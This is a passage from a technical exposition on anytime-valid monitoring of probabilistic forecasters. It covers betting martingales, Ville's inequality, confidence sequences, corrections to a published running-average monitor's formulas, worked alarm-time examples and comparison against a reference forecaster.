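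The monitor can also test the looser hypothesis that the true probability always lies within a set of admissible values. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, and share Lai and colleagues' objection that no forecaster is exactly right. In their method, the model supplies the set after each history. For instance, a forecast of 0.75 with a tolerance of 0.10 becomes the range from 0.65 to 0.85. The approach works only if someone can say in advance which errors are small enough to ignore.

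### Betting against the forecaster

Imagine that the monitor starts with one unit of money and bets against the forecaster in every round. After seeing $p_t$, it stakes everything it has on a pair of payoffs. Its wealth is multiplied by $e_t(1)$ if the event happens and by $e_t(0)$ if it does not. Neither payoff may be negative, and the bet must be *fair*, meaning that the monitor cannot expect to gain if the forecast is right:

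$$p_t\,e_t(1) + (1-p_t)\,e_t(0) \le 1.$$

A proper score supplies such bets directly. Under the null hypothesis the excess loss averages zero, so the payoff

$$e_t(y) = 1 + c\,\big[S(p_t,y) - H(p_t)\big]$$

averages exactly 1 for any constant $c$. The Brier excess always lies between −1/8 and 1, which keeps the payoff non-negative for any $c$ from −1 to 8. A positive $c$ is a bet that the forecaster is overconfident, and a negative $c$ a bet on underconfidence.

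With $c=1$ and a forecast of 0.9, the excess is −0.08 if the event happens and +0.72 if it doesn't, so the payoffs are 0.92 and 1.72. The average payoff is $0.9\times0.92+0.1\times1.72=1$ if the true probability is 0.9, as forecast, and 1.08 if it is 0.8.

After $t$ rounds the wealth is the product of the payoffs so far, $W_t = e_1(y_1)\,e_2(y_2)\cdots e_t(y_t)$. Under the null hypothesis, its expected next value given the past is at most its current value. Statisticians call a non-negative process that starts at 1 and has this property a *test supermartingale*. Kurečka and colleagues show that, conversely, every test supermartingale is the wealth of someone making fair bets, with each round's payoff equal to the new wealth divided by the old.

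The next step is to show that large wealth is improbable if the forecaster is honest. Since wealth starts at 1 and cannot be expected to grow, $E[W_t]\le1$ at every fixed time $t$. Now compare two quantities. One equals 1 when $W_t\ge1/\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The other is $\alpha W_t$, which is at least 1 in the first case and at least 0 in the second, so it is never the smaller of the two. Taking expectations gives Markov's inequality:

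$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha\,E[W_t] \le \alpha.$$

At any one time chosen in advance, an honest forecaster therefore faces wealth of 20 or more with probability at most 5%.

So far this is only a guarantee for a single look. Ville proved in 1939 that the same bound covers the whole run:

$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

The proof uses a monitor that stops betting when its wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$. Not betting has a payoff of 1 whatever happens, which is a fair bet, so the stopped monitor's wealth is still a test supermartingale. If the original monitor's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ at any time up to $n$, the stopped monitor still has at least $1/\alpha$ at time $n$. Markov's inequality at time $n$ therefore shows that the probability of reaching $1/\alpha$ by then is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds for every $n$, so it also holds for an unlimited run.

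The monitor therefore raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.05$. It may check the wealth after every outcome, stop at any time, or continue after the wealth falls just short of the threshold. It can also report the reciprocal of the wealth, capped at 1, as a $p$-value that remains valid under continuous checking.

The next table shows the drawback of this protection by comparing the wealth from the bet above with Spiegelhalter's $Z$ for a forecaster who has said 0.9 a hundred times.

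| Failures in 100 | $Z$ | Wealth with $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 5.3 |
| 18 | 2.67 | 18.6 |
| 19 | 3.00 | 34.8 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 65.1 |

A test planned for exactly 100 outcomes would reject the forecaster at 16 failures. The betting monitor needs 19 by then, but it could have raised the alarm sooner if the failures had come early, and with only 16 it can keep monitoring. In the first row, the number of failures exactly matches the forecast, and the monitor's wealth falls to about an eighth of its starting value.

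Bets against a range of probabilities must be fair for every value in it. Kurečka and colleagues give an example for the range from 0.65 to 0.85, in which the bet pays 1.1 if the event happens and 0.4 if it does not. Within the range, the average payoff is highest at 0.85, where it is 0.995. If the true probability is 0.95, the average payoff rises to 1.065. The bet therefore gains on average only against a forecaster far enough outside the tolerance.

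### Confidence sequences

The monitor can report an interval after each outcome, not only an alarm. These intervals form a confidence sequence if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its target. A monitor that reports a confidence sequence is therefore uniformly sound.

Betting produces such intervals. Suppose the target is a single unknown number, such as the constant bias of a coin. Molitor and colleagues describe the standard construction, which runs a separate wealth process against every candidate value and keeps the values whose wealth is still below $1/\delta$. By Ville's inequality, the wealth from betting against the true value ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the interval always contains the true value.

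In score monitoring the target moves, because the average expected loss changes with every forecast and every true probability. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, handle moving targets with an exponential form of wealth. For a single forecaster's Brier loss, let $D_t$ be the sum so far of each loss minus its true conditional expectation. The monitor can't compute $D_t$, but for any fixed $\lambda$ the process

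$$L_t = \exp\!\big(\lambda D_t - \lambda^2 t/8\big)$$

is a test supermartingale whatever the true probabilities are. The term $\lambda^2t/8$ is just large enough to cancel the growth that a loss between 0 and 1 can cause. Ville's inequality then limits $D_t$ at all times at once, and with it the distance between the average loss the monitor has seen and the average expected loss it wants to know. The alignment monitor of Henzinger and colleagues uses a refined version whose intervals adapt to how much the scores vary.

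Those intervals estimate a score but, as Kurečka and colleagues point out, don't by themselves test whether the forecaster is honest. To test that, the monitor can check whether the interval contains the average self-expected score, as it should if the forecaster is honest. If the average falls outside, the monitor can raise an alarm, and the probability of ever doing so falsely is at most $\delta$. Unlike a wealth of 20, the interval also indicates how large the discrepancy is.

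### What the guarantee depends on

The argument makes few assumptions, but an honest forecaster can lose its protection if any of them fails.

The forecast must be recorded before the outcome is known. Suppose an archive lets a forecaster enter 0.9 after events that happened and 0.1 after events that didn't. Every Brier loss is then 0.01, while the self-expected score is 0.09. A bet with $c=-1$ gains 8% in every round and triggers the alarm at the 39th outcome, even though the fault is in the record-keeping. If the forecaster enters 1 and 0 instead, the excess of the loss over the self-expected score is always zero, so no bet on it can raise an alarm.

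The protocol also requires the true probability to be fixed before the forecast, which is stricter than necessary for this guarantee. Choe and Ramdas allow the true probability to be set after the forecast, even in response to it, because their proof requires only that both numbers be fixed before the outcome is drawn. The false-alarm guarantee therefore still holds when forecasts influence outcomes, though alarms are then harder to interpret.

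A monitor must choose its bets and weights using only past data and the current forecast. If it chose between $c=1$ and $c=-1$ after seeing each outcome, it would always pick the winning side. With forecasts of 0.9, its payoff would be 1.08 when the event happens and 1.72 when it doesn't, so every honest forecaster would set off the alarm within 39 outcomes. A program can make this mistake by accident if it adjusts a weight using an average that already includes the current outcome. The monitor can still learn from earlier outcomes when choosing its current bet.

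Wealth must also stay non-negative, since Markov's inequality fails for quantities that can go below zero. This is easy to ensure with bounded scores, but the logarithmic score is unbounded. If the forecast is 0.999 and the event fails, the logarithmic excess is 6.9, and a bet with $c=-1$ would multiply the wealth by −5.9. No negative $c$ is safe for every forecast. The monitor can reduce the stake when the forecast is extreme, which is allowed because it sees the forecast before the outcome. Or it can choose a rival probability $r_t$ and use the payoffs $r_t/p_t$ if the event happens and $(1-r_t)/(1-p_t)$ if it doesn't. These are never negative and average exactly 1 under the forecast. The logarithm of the wealth is then the forecaster's total logarithmic loss minus that of the rival probabilities.

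Intervals for the average loss also need some kind of limit on the losses. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability $1-10^{-9}$ to success on each trial when the true probability is 0.999. The expected logarithmic loss is about 0.021 per trial, nearly all of it from rare failures, each with a loss of 20.7. There is about a 90% chance that the first hundred trials contain no failure, which leaves the observed loss practically zero. An interval based only on the spread of the observed losses would then be too narrow to include the expected loss. For unbounded scores, Choe and Ramdas offer a method that rescales the scores, as well as intervals that are approximately valid for long records.

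The monitor must choose its betting rule in advance or average over several. Suppose it runs one wealth process with $c=1$ and another with $c=-1$, and raises an alarm when either reaches 20. The probability of a false alarm may then be as high as 10%. Raising an alarm only when the average of the two reaches 20 brings the bound back to 5%, because the average also starts at 1 and cannot be expected to grow. Averaging makes the monitor only slightly less sensitive. After the hundred forecasts of 0.9, it needs 20 failures to raise an alarm, whereas the one-sided monitor needed 19.

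Kurečka and colleagues average the wealth of 300 betting rules, drawn at random before monitoring begins. They show that this average equals the wealth of a single bettor who shifts money towards the rules that have done best so far. It is always at least 1/300 of the best rule's wealth. By contrast, each restart of a losing process with fresh money adds another chance of a false alarm, so unlimited restarts bring back the problem of repeated testing.

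Outcomes that resolve late or overlap need separate treatment. Suppose an honest forecaster says 90% on each of ten days about the same event at the end of the month. If the monitor counts these as ten rounds with $c=1$ and the event doesn't happen, the monitor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.72 ten times, to 227. The event has a 10% chance of not happening, so the chance of a false alarm from this event alone is already twice the 5% limit.

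Questions with deadlines can also cause false alarms. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 events that might happen during the year. About ten should happen, perhaps six of them by the end of June. A monitor that scores each question as soon as it resolves will by then have scored six successes and no failures, because no question can resolve to "no" before 31 December. Each success multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.72, so six raise it to about 26. The monitor can avoid this bias by waiting until the deadline to score all the questions.

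The monitor can treat forecasts made at the same time as a single round and average their payoffs. That average is fair however strongly the outcomes are correlated. The monitor can handle a fixed delay by splitting the record into several series. For example, if each evening's forecast is for the weather three days later, taking every third forecast gives three series, and within each one the previous outcome is known before the next forecast. If each series has its own wealth and a threshold of $3/\alpha$, the three error probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$. Choe and Ramdas also treat delayed forecasts separately.

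The proof requires only that each bet be fair given everything that came before it. The outcomes need not be independent, and the process that generates them need not be *stationary* (governed by the same probabilities throughout) or *Markov* (dependent on the past only through its present state). For example, wet days can come in spells and the climate can change.

Monitoring a forecaster is easier than monitoring a system with hidden states, because the forecaster states a probability for every outcome. In their work on fairness, Henzinger and colleagues assume that a system with hidden states has already settled into its long-run behaviour, and that the monitor knows a limit on how quickly the effect of the starting point fades. They need these assumptions because they estimate a long-run property of the system from a single run.

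Kurečka and colleagues also checked the guarantee by simulation. At a level of 5%, they ran their monitors 300 times on each of 148 combinations of system and model in which the model was correct or its admissible range contained the truth. The observed false alarm rate stayed below 5% for every combination.

### Nothing is lost by betting

A sound monitor can work without bets. For example, it might count runs of wet days, or compare this month with last, to decide when to raise an alarm. But Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, no sound monitor beats every betting monitor, however elaborate its rule.

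Their theorem applies to models that, after every history, allow a *convex polytope* of distributions for the next outcome, meaning all mixtures of some finite list of distributions. For binary outcomes this is a range of probabilities, and an exact forecast is a range of zero width. For any monitor whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its first alarm no later, on every history the model allows. The history may include any side information that takes finitely many values. Forecasts given as whole percentages can count as side information, so the theorem also covers a forecaster whose method nobody knows.

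The idea is easiest to see for a model that gives exact probabilities. Let the wealth after $t$ outcomes be

$$W_t = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\text{the given monitor ever raises an alarm} \mid \text{history up to } t),$$

computed as if the model were true. At the start this is at most 1, because the given monitor is sound. If it is less than 1, the bettor keeps the difference aside as cash. Afterwards the probability rises and falls with the outcomes, but its expected next value is always its current value, so $W_t$ is the wealth from a series of fair bets. When the given monitor raises its alarm, the probability becomes 1 and the wealth is at least $1/\alpha$. The betting monitor must therefore have raised its own alarm by then.

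When a range of probabilities is admissible, a bet must be fair under every admissible process. We can ensure this by replacing the probability in the formula with its worst case, the highest probability of an alarm under any admissible process. This works because the set of admissible processes is *fork-convex*, which means that if we follow one admissible process up to some moment and then switch to another, or to a mixture of the two, the result is still admissible. Today's worst case therefore already allows for a switch to whichever process is worst tomorrow, so the worst-case probability can't rise on average from one day to the next under any admissible process.

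The published proof reaches this point using *e-processes*, a more general measure of evidence. Under each admissible process, an e-process must stay below some test supermartingale, which may differ from one admissible process to another. By a result in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, any sound monitor defines an e-process that is 0 before the alarm and $1/\alpha$ after it. An earlier theorem then uses fork-convexity to replace these supermartingales with a single one that works for every admissible process.

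The conclusion can fail without fork-convexity. One example is the hypothesis that a coin has a constant but unspecified bias. A coin whose bias switches from 0.3 to 0.8 halfway through violates the hypothesis, so this family of processes is not fork-convex. A bet that is fair for every bias must be fair both when heads is almost certain and when tails is, so neither payoff can exceed 1. The bettor's wealth can therefore never grow, even if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails for a thousand tosses, which is extremely unlikely under any constant bias.

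The theorem shows that a suitable betting monitor exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. The formula for $W_t$ starts from a monitor that someone has already designed, and the resulting bets may depend on the entire history. A monitor that bets only on scores uses much less information, so the theorem does not show that it will raise an alarm quickly, or at all.

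## The running-average monitor, step by step

The alignment monitor of Henzinger and colleagues does not bet. After each outcome it reports an interval for the average expected loss so far,

$$\mu_t = \frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t \bar S(p_i,q_i).$$

Turning that estimate into a test of the forecaster takes one more stored number and a decision rule.

### Inputs, memory and the update

Before monitoring starts, the user fixes an error probability $\delta$ and a scoring rule whose losses lie between known limits $a$ and $b$. The formulas depend on these limits only through the range $\sigma = b-a$, which is 1 for both the binary Brier score and the spherical score. The monitor then receives one forecast and one outcome per round.

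Between rounds, the monitor stores three numbers, all starting at zero: the count $t$, the mean loss $\bar s$, and the accumulated squared deviation $V$, which is the sum of the squared gaps between each loss and the mean of the losses before it. When a forecast $p$ and its outcome $y$ arrive, the monitor takes four steps.

1. Compute the loss $s = S(p,y)$ and add 1 to $t$.
2. Add $(s-\bar s)^2$ to $V$, using the old mean.
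3. Replace the mean with $\big((t-1)\,\bar s + s\big)/t$.
4. Compute the half-width $\varepsilon$ from $t$ and $V$, and report the interval from $\bar s - \varepsilon$ to $\bar s + \varepsilon$.

Step 2 must come before step 3 because the proof compares each loss with a prediction fixed before the outcome, and a mean that included the new loss would depend on that outcome.

Theorem 1 of the paper states what the monitor achieves. For any bounded scoring rule and any true probabilities,

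$$P(\bar s_t-\varepsilon_t \le \mu_t \le \bar s_t+\varepsilon_t \ \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

By the theorem, the monitor's memory use also stays constant as the number of rounds grows. The monitor stores only three numbers and never rereads old forecasts or outcomes. The time per round depends only on how long the score takes to compute.

### The half-width

With one correction, explained below, the half-width is

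$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\sqrt{2.13\,N g + 1.76\,\sigma^2 g^2} + 1.33\,\sigma g}{t},$$

$$N = \max(1, V_t), \qquad g = 2\ln\frac{\pi(1+\ln N)}{\sqrt6} + \ln\frac2\delta .$$

The first term under the root measures how much the losses have varied. It dominates in a long record, where the half-width is about $1.46\sqrt g$ times the usual standard error $\sqrt{V_t}/t$, so steady losses give a narrow interval.

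The factor $g$ accounts for continuous checking. Its second part, $\ln(2/\delta)$, is 3.69 for $\delta=0.05$. The 2 appears because the interval has two ends. The first part grows slowly with $N$: $g$ is 4.2 at $N=1$, 6.6 at $N=10$ and 9.6 at $N=1{,}000{,}000$.

The two terms containing $\sigma$ guard against large losses that have not happened yet. After a hundred successful forecasts of 0.999, the losses have barely varied, but with these terms the half-width is still 0.12. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, simulated intervals without this protection by putting the observed variance into a formula meant for a known variance. For a 0/1 outcome with probability 0.01, these intervals were too narrow and missed the true mean too often, while a method that accounted for the outcome's range kept its error rate below the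 limit.

The protection makes the first intervals too wide to be useful. Suppose the forecaster says 0.9 three times, and the event happens the first two times but not the third. The losses are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.81, the mean after three rounds is 0.277, and $V$ is 0.64. Since $N$ is still 1, the half-widths after each round are 11.9, 5.9 and 4.0. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, so every interval covers the whole range. At $\delta=0.05$, the half-width cannot fall below 1 before the 12th outcome.

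### Two errors in the printed algorithm

The paper prints $\ln N$ where the formula above has $1+\ln N$. The printed $g$ is undefined at $N=1$ because it contains the logarithm of zero. $N$ equals 1 until the squared deviations add up to more than 1, which takes about 17 outcomes for an honest forecaster who always says 0.9.

The algorithm in the paper starts $N$ at 1 and adds every squared deviation to it, so it computes $1+V$ instead of $\max(1,V)$. This is harmless in itself, since a larger $N$ only widens the interval, and it usually avoids the undefined value. But the printed $g$ can then make the half-width negative. After one successful forecast of 0.9, $N$ is 1.0001, the printed $g$ is −14.2 and the half-width is −0.87, so the lower end of the interval is above the upper end.

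Howard and colleagues' general boundary shows where the missing 1 belongs. It divides the accumulated deviation into stretches, numbered from $k=0$, and allows an error probability of $\alpha/h(k)$ in each. The function $h$ must increase, and the reciprocals $1/h(k)$ must add up to at most 1. The constants 2.13, 1.76 and 1.33 correspond to stretches that each end at $e$ times their starting value, with the first starting at 1. The matching choice is

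$$h(k) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}(k+1)^2,$$

because the reciprocals of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on add up to $\pi^2/6$. The boundary evaluates $h$ at $k=\ln N$, and $\ln h(\ln N) + \ln(2/\delta)$ is the corrected $g$. Henzinger and colleagues instead give $h$ as $6/(\pi^2x^2)$, which is upside down and lacks the 1.

The other error is in the update for the mean, printed as $\frac1t\cdot(t-1)\cdot\bar s + s$, which divides the old total by $t$ but not the new loss. If every loss were 0.01, the stored value after 100 outcomes would be 0.505. With brackets around $(t-1)\,\bar s + s$, it stays at 0.01. Both errors look like slips in writing out the algorithm and don't affect the method, but code copied from the page would not have the guarantee in Theorem 1.

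### Why the interval holds at every time

The proof begins with the exponential wealth used earlier for confidence sequences, but it charges for the variation actually observed instead of the worst possible variation. Let $D_t$ again be the sum of each loss minus its true conditional expectation. For any $\lambda$ from 0 up to, but not including, $1/\sigma$, define

$$L_t = \exp\big(\lambda D_t - \psi(\lambda)V_t\big), \qquad \psi(\lambda) = \frac{-\ln(1-\sigma\lambda)-\sigma\lambda}{\sigma^2}.$$

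Choe and Ramdas show that $L_t$ is a test supermartingale. The argument rests on an inequality that holds for every number $\xi \ge -\sigma$:

$$\exp\big(\lambda\xi-\psi(\lambda)\xi^2\big) \le 1+\lambda\xi.$$

Let $m$ be the true expected value of the next loss $s$, and set $\xi = s-\bar s$, the gap between that loss and the old mean. In the next round $L_t$ is multiplied by

$$\exp\big(\lambda(s-m)-\psi(\lambda)\xi^2\big) \le e^{\lambda(\bar s-m)}\big(1+\lambda(s-\bar s)\big).$$

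Since $s$ has mean $m$, the right-hand side has mean $e^x(1-x)$, where $x=\lambda(\bar s-m)$. This is at most 1 for every $x$, so the expected wealth cannot grow, even if $\bar s$ predicts the next loss poorly.

By Ville's inequality, $L_t$ stays below $1/\alpha$ for the whole run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Taking logarithms gives

$$D_t < \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\psi(\lambda)V_t}{\lambda} \quad\text{for every } t.$$

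For one value of $\lambda$, this limit is a straight line in $V_t$. But the random deviations of a sum grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{V_t}$, so any single line becomes loose as the record grows, and the interval would never shrink to zero width. Howard and colleagues solve this by "stitching", which means choosing a suitable line for each stretch of $V_t$ and drawing a smooth curve above all the lines. Under the $h$ given above, the first stretch receives 61% of the permitted error, the second 15% and the third 7%. The same argument applied to $-D_t$ gives the other end of the interval, and each end uses half of $\delta$.

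### From an interval to a verdict

An interval for $\mu_t$, like the average loss, depends on both the difficulty of the events and the forecaster's errors, so only an extreme interval is conclusive by itself. A perfect forecaster of binary events has an expected Brier loss of at most 0.25, so an interval entirely above 0.25 rules out a perfect forecaster.

For the comparison outlined earlier, the monitor also keeps a fourth number, the average self-expected score

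$$\bar h_t = \frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t H(p_i).$$

It concludes that the forecaster is misaligned the first time $\bar h_t$ lies outside the interval.

If the forecaster is aligned, the expected loss in each round is $H(p_i)$, so $\mu_t = \bar h_t$ at every $t$. A false alarm then means that the interval has missed $\mu_t$, and by Theorem 1 the probability that this ever happens is at most $\delta$. Howard and colleagues give the same argument for a fixed target, and it also works here because $\mu_t$ and $\bar h_t$ stay equal as they change. If the whole interval is above $\bar h_t$, the forecaster has done worse than the forecasts implied, and if the whole interval is below, it has done better. Each kind of false alarm has probability at most $\delta/2$.

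Kurečka and colleagues object that this monitor comes with no guarantee about when it will raise an alarm. They are right that the paper gives none, but a weaker guarantee is easy to derive. The half-width shrinks to zero as the record grows, so the monitor is certain to raise an alarm eventually if the average expected excess of the loss over the self-expected score stays more than some fixed distance from zero.

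Howard and colleagues also warn against reporting only the overlap of all the intervals so far. This is valid when the target is constant, but $\mu_t$ changes over time. If a forecaster improves, later intervals can be correct without overlapping earlier ones.

### A worked example

Take a forecaster who always says 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6, with $\delta=0.05$. The Brier loss is 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not, so the expected loss is

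$$0.6\times0.01+0.4\times0.81 = 0.33,$$

while the self-expected score is 0.09. The variance of each loss is $0.8^2\times0.6\times0.4 = 0.1536$. To find a typical alarm time, assume that the mean loss is exactly 0.33 and that $V_t = 0.1536\,t$.

| Outcomes | $N$ | $g$ | Half-width | Interval | Contains 0.09? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 | 6.41 | 0.437 | −0.107 to 0.767 | Yes |
| 116 | 17.8 | 6.90 | 0.239 | 0.091 to 0.569 | No |
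| 1,000 | 153.6 | 7.78 | 0.062 | 0.268 to 0.392 | No |

The alarm comes at the 116th outcome, when the half-width first falls below the gap of 0.24. A real run would usually take slightly longer, because the early means are poor predictions and add a little to $V_t$. Including this and computing $N$ as $1+V$ moves the alarm to about the 121st outcome. Chance matters more than either adjustment, since alarm times vary between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 25 outcomes. Using the uncorrected $g$ would raise the alarm at the 105th outcome, but without the guarantee.

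Without the self-expected score for comparison, the monitor would have to wait until the whole interval was above 0.25. That takes about 640 outcomes.

The choice of units also has a small effect. On Brier's original scale, where every loss is twice as large, the alarm comes at about the 127th outcome. Doubling the losses quadruples $V_t$, which raises $g$ because the first stretch still begins at 1.

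### How much the convenient formula costs

The monitor takes 116 outcomes to detect a forecaster who is wrong by 30 percentage points every time, which is slow for such a large error. Much of the delay comes from the stitched formula. Howard and colleagues recommend it only when a simple closed form is vital, and Choe and Ramdas report that it is usually looser than their default method, which averages $L_t$ over many values of $\lambda$. The average is still a test supermartingale, and a computer can find the resulting limit on $D_t$ numerically.

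The next table applies the same decision rule with different intervals. The second interval is the averaged version of the stitched interval. The third also averages over $\lambda$, but assumes a variance of 1/4 per outcome, the largest a loss between 0 and 1 can have. Both are tuned to be tightest near an accumulated variance of 10. The last row uses the averaged pair of bets described earlier, with $c=1$ and $c=-1$. All figures assume the outcomes match their true frequencies.

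| Method | Says 0.9, truth 0.6 | Says 0.99, truth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stitched interval, corrected | 116 | about 960 |
| Averaged interval, observed variation | 49 | about 450 |
| Averaged interval, worst-case variance | 40 | about 1,960 |
| Pair of bets | 23 | about 150 |

The averaged interval more than halves the wait in both cases and has the same guarantee. Allowing for the worst case is slightly faster in the first example, where the losses vary a lot anyway, but by far the slowest method in the second, where they vary little. The bets are faster still because they only have to be fair if the forecasts are correct, whereas an interval has to contain the average expected loss whatever the true probabilities are. Betting therefore suits someone who only needs an alarm, and the averaged interval suits someone who also wants to know how large the discrepancy is.

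The monitor can also measure variation around a different prediction of the next loss. The proof allows any prediction that is fixed before the outcome and lies in the scoring rule's range, and both Howard and colleagues and Choe and Ramdas point out that better predictions narrow the interval. When the difficulty of the events varies, the self-expected score $H(p_t)$ is an obvious candidate. For example, if a forecaster correctly alternates between 0.5 and 1, the losses alternate between 0.25 and 0 with no randomness. Comparing these losses with the running mean still adds about 0.016 to $V_t$ per outcome, while comparing them with $H(p_t)$ adds nothing.

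This substitution helps less when the forecaster is misaligned, because $H(p_t)$ is then a poor prediction of the loss. In the worked example, it would delay the stitched monitor's alarm from the 116th outcome to the 135th. The user has to choose one version in advance, or run both and give each a share of $\delta$.

### Running times and example runs

Henzinger and colleagues timed the monitor on an Apple M2 Pro, a laptop-class chip, over runs of 10,000 rounds. With the Brier score and 10 possible outcomes, a round took 197 microseconds on average, including 42 for scoring. With a million possible outcomes, it took 259 microseconds, including 72 for scoring. Scoring takes longer as the number of possible outcomes grows, but fixed overhead accounts for most of the total, since 100,000 times as many outcomes added less than a third to it. At 259 microseconds per round, the monitor could process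 almost 4,000 rounds a second.

The example runs use eight Markov chains from the PRISM benchmark suite, a standard collection of probabilistic models for testing verification software. Every state was given a 1% chance of returning to the start, so that no run could get stuck in one part of the system. Each model's transition probabilities were then corrupted in two ways, by adding random noise or by replacing each probability with its rescaled reciprocal, which makes unlikely transitions likely. The monitor ran once for 1,000 steps on every combination of system, corruption and score. For comparison with the intervals, the plots also show the expected scores of the true system and of models that treat all states, or all possible next states, as equally likely.

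In a separate example based on bank loans, the model reversed several transition probabilities. For instance, it gave a probability of 0.2 that the next applicant would come from a particular group, when the true probability was 0.8. The monitor's interval clearly excluded the score that a forecaster using the true probabilities would have received. Those probabilities are known only in a simulation, so in practice the self-expected score is used for the comparison instead.

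These runs illustrate how the intervals behave, but one run per setting is not enough to check a 95% guarantee. The paper reports no alarm times for this monitor because the monitor has no decision rule.

The simplest runs, in the paper's appendix, use a binary event with a true probability of 0.35 or 0.9 and constant forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Adding the self-expected score shows what the decision rule would conclude. The alarm times below use the corrected formula with $\delta=0.05$ and again assume outcomes occur at their true frequencies.

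| Truth | Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Self-expected score | Excess | Alarm after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | +0.20 | 148 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.24 | +0.05 | 349 |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.16 | +0.27 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.09 | +0.64 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 430 |

When the truth is 0.35, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6 are equally wrong and have the same expected loss, so the monitor's intervals settle around the same value for both. But the forecast of 0.1 implies a much lower loss, so the decision rule flags it in less than half the time it takes to flag 0.6. When the truth is 0.9, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same excess, but the losses vary less at 0.6, so the interval is narrower and the alarm comes sooner.

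## Testing a forecaster against a reference forecaster

So far the monitor has compared the forecaster's loss with the self-expected score, which it computes from the forecaster's own forecasts. That comparison is useless for a forecaster who always forecasts 0.5. A reference forecaster gives the monitor an outside standard, as long as both forecast the same outcomes.

### The difference in loss

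In each round the monitor records two forecasts before the outcome arrives, $p$ from the forecaster and $r$ from the reference. It then computes the difference between their Brier losses,

$$D = (p-y)^2-(r-y)^2,$$

which is positive when the forecaster did worse. If the true probability is $q$, each expected loss is $q(1-q)$ plus the squared distance between the forecast and $q$. The first part is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels:

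$$E[D] = (p-q)^2-(r-q)^2 .$$

The difficulty of the events therefore cancels out of the expected difference in loss, and the reference has the lower expected loss whenever its forecasts are closer to the true probabilities.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.8, the forecaster says 0.5, and an honest and informed reference forecaster says 0.8. The forecaster's Brier score minus the reference's is 0.21 if the event happens and −0.39 if it doesn't, so the average difference is $0.8\times0.21-0.2\times0.39=0.09$. In the self-expected test, the same forecaster's average excess is exactly zero.

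The reference can beat the forecaster without being right. If it forecast 1 every time, it would be off by 20 percentage points but would still score better by 0.05 per outcome.

### Losing proves more than winning

If the forecaster states the true probability, then $E[D]=-(r-q)^2$, which is never positive. Under any proper scoring rule, no reference can have a lower expected loss than a forecaster that states the true probabilities. So if the monitor establishes that the forecaster has a higher expected loss than some reference, at least some of the stated probabilities were false.

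The average expected difference is also a lower bound on the forecaster's mean squared distance from the truth, because $(r-q)^2$ cannot be negative and so $E[D]$ is at most $(p-q)^2$. If the average is 0.09, the forecasts' root-mean-square distance from the truth is at least 30 percentage points.

For this argument to show that a forecaster misuses its own information, the reference must be "based on no more information", a phrase that Lai and colleagues quote from Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid's version of such a test. Suppose satellite images put the chance of rain at 90% on half the days and at 10% on the rest, and only the reference has them. A forecaster without the images, and with no pattern in past weather to use, is right to say 50%, but it will trail the reference by an average of 0.16 per day because it lacks the images.

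A forecaster can beat or tie the reference and still be misaligned. The next table gives expected score differences when the true probability is 0.8. The fourth column gives the difference that the forecaster's own probabilities imply, $-(r-p)^2$.

| Forecaster | Reference | Expected difference | Difference implied by the forecasts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.09 | −0.09 | +0.18 |
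| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

The forecaster who says 0.7 draws with one reference and beats another, but is misaligned in both cases, as the last column shows. A forecaster who believes 0.7 should expect to beat a reference of 0.9 by 0.04 per outcome, so even a draw is evidence against the forecasts.

The excess on a single outcome has a familiar form:

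$$D + (r-p)^2 = 2(r-p)(y-p).$$

This is the forecast error multiplied by a weight that the monitor knows in advance, as in Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid's test. If the reference forecast is always 0.5, the weight is $1-2p$ and the excess is the same as in the self-expected test. The self-expected test is therefore a comparison with a reference of 0.5, and it fails against a forecaster who says 0.5 because the two forecasts are identical.

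### No worse at any step

A monitor may test whether the forecaster is worse than the reference, which is a separate question from whether the forecasts are true. "No worse" has two meanings, which lead to different tests.

The stricter one requires the forecaster's expected loss to be no higher than the reference's in every round, given the history. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, test this hypothesis by betting. Let $m=(p+r)/2$ be the midpoint between the two forecasts. Under the Brier score, the forecaster is no worse in a round exactly when the truth is on the forecaster's side of $m$, or at $m$ itself. The monitor picks a probability $b$ on the reference's side and uses these payoffs:

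$$e(1)=\frac{b}{m},\qquad e(0)=\frac{1-b}{1-m}.$$

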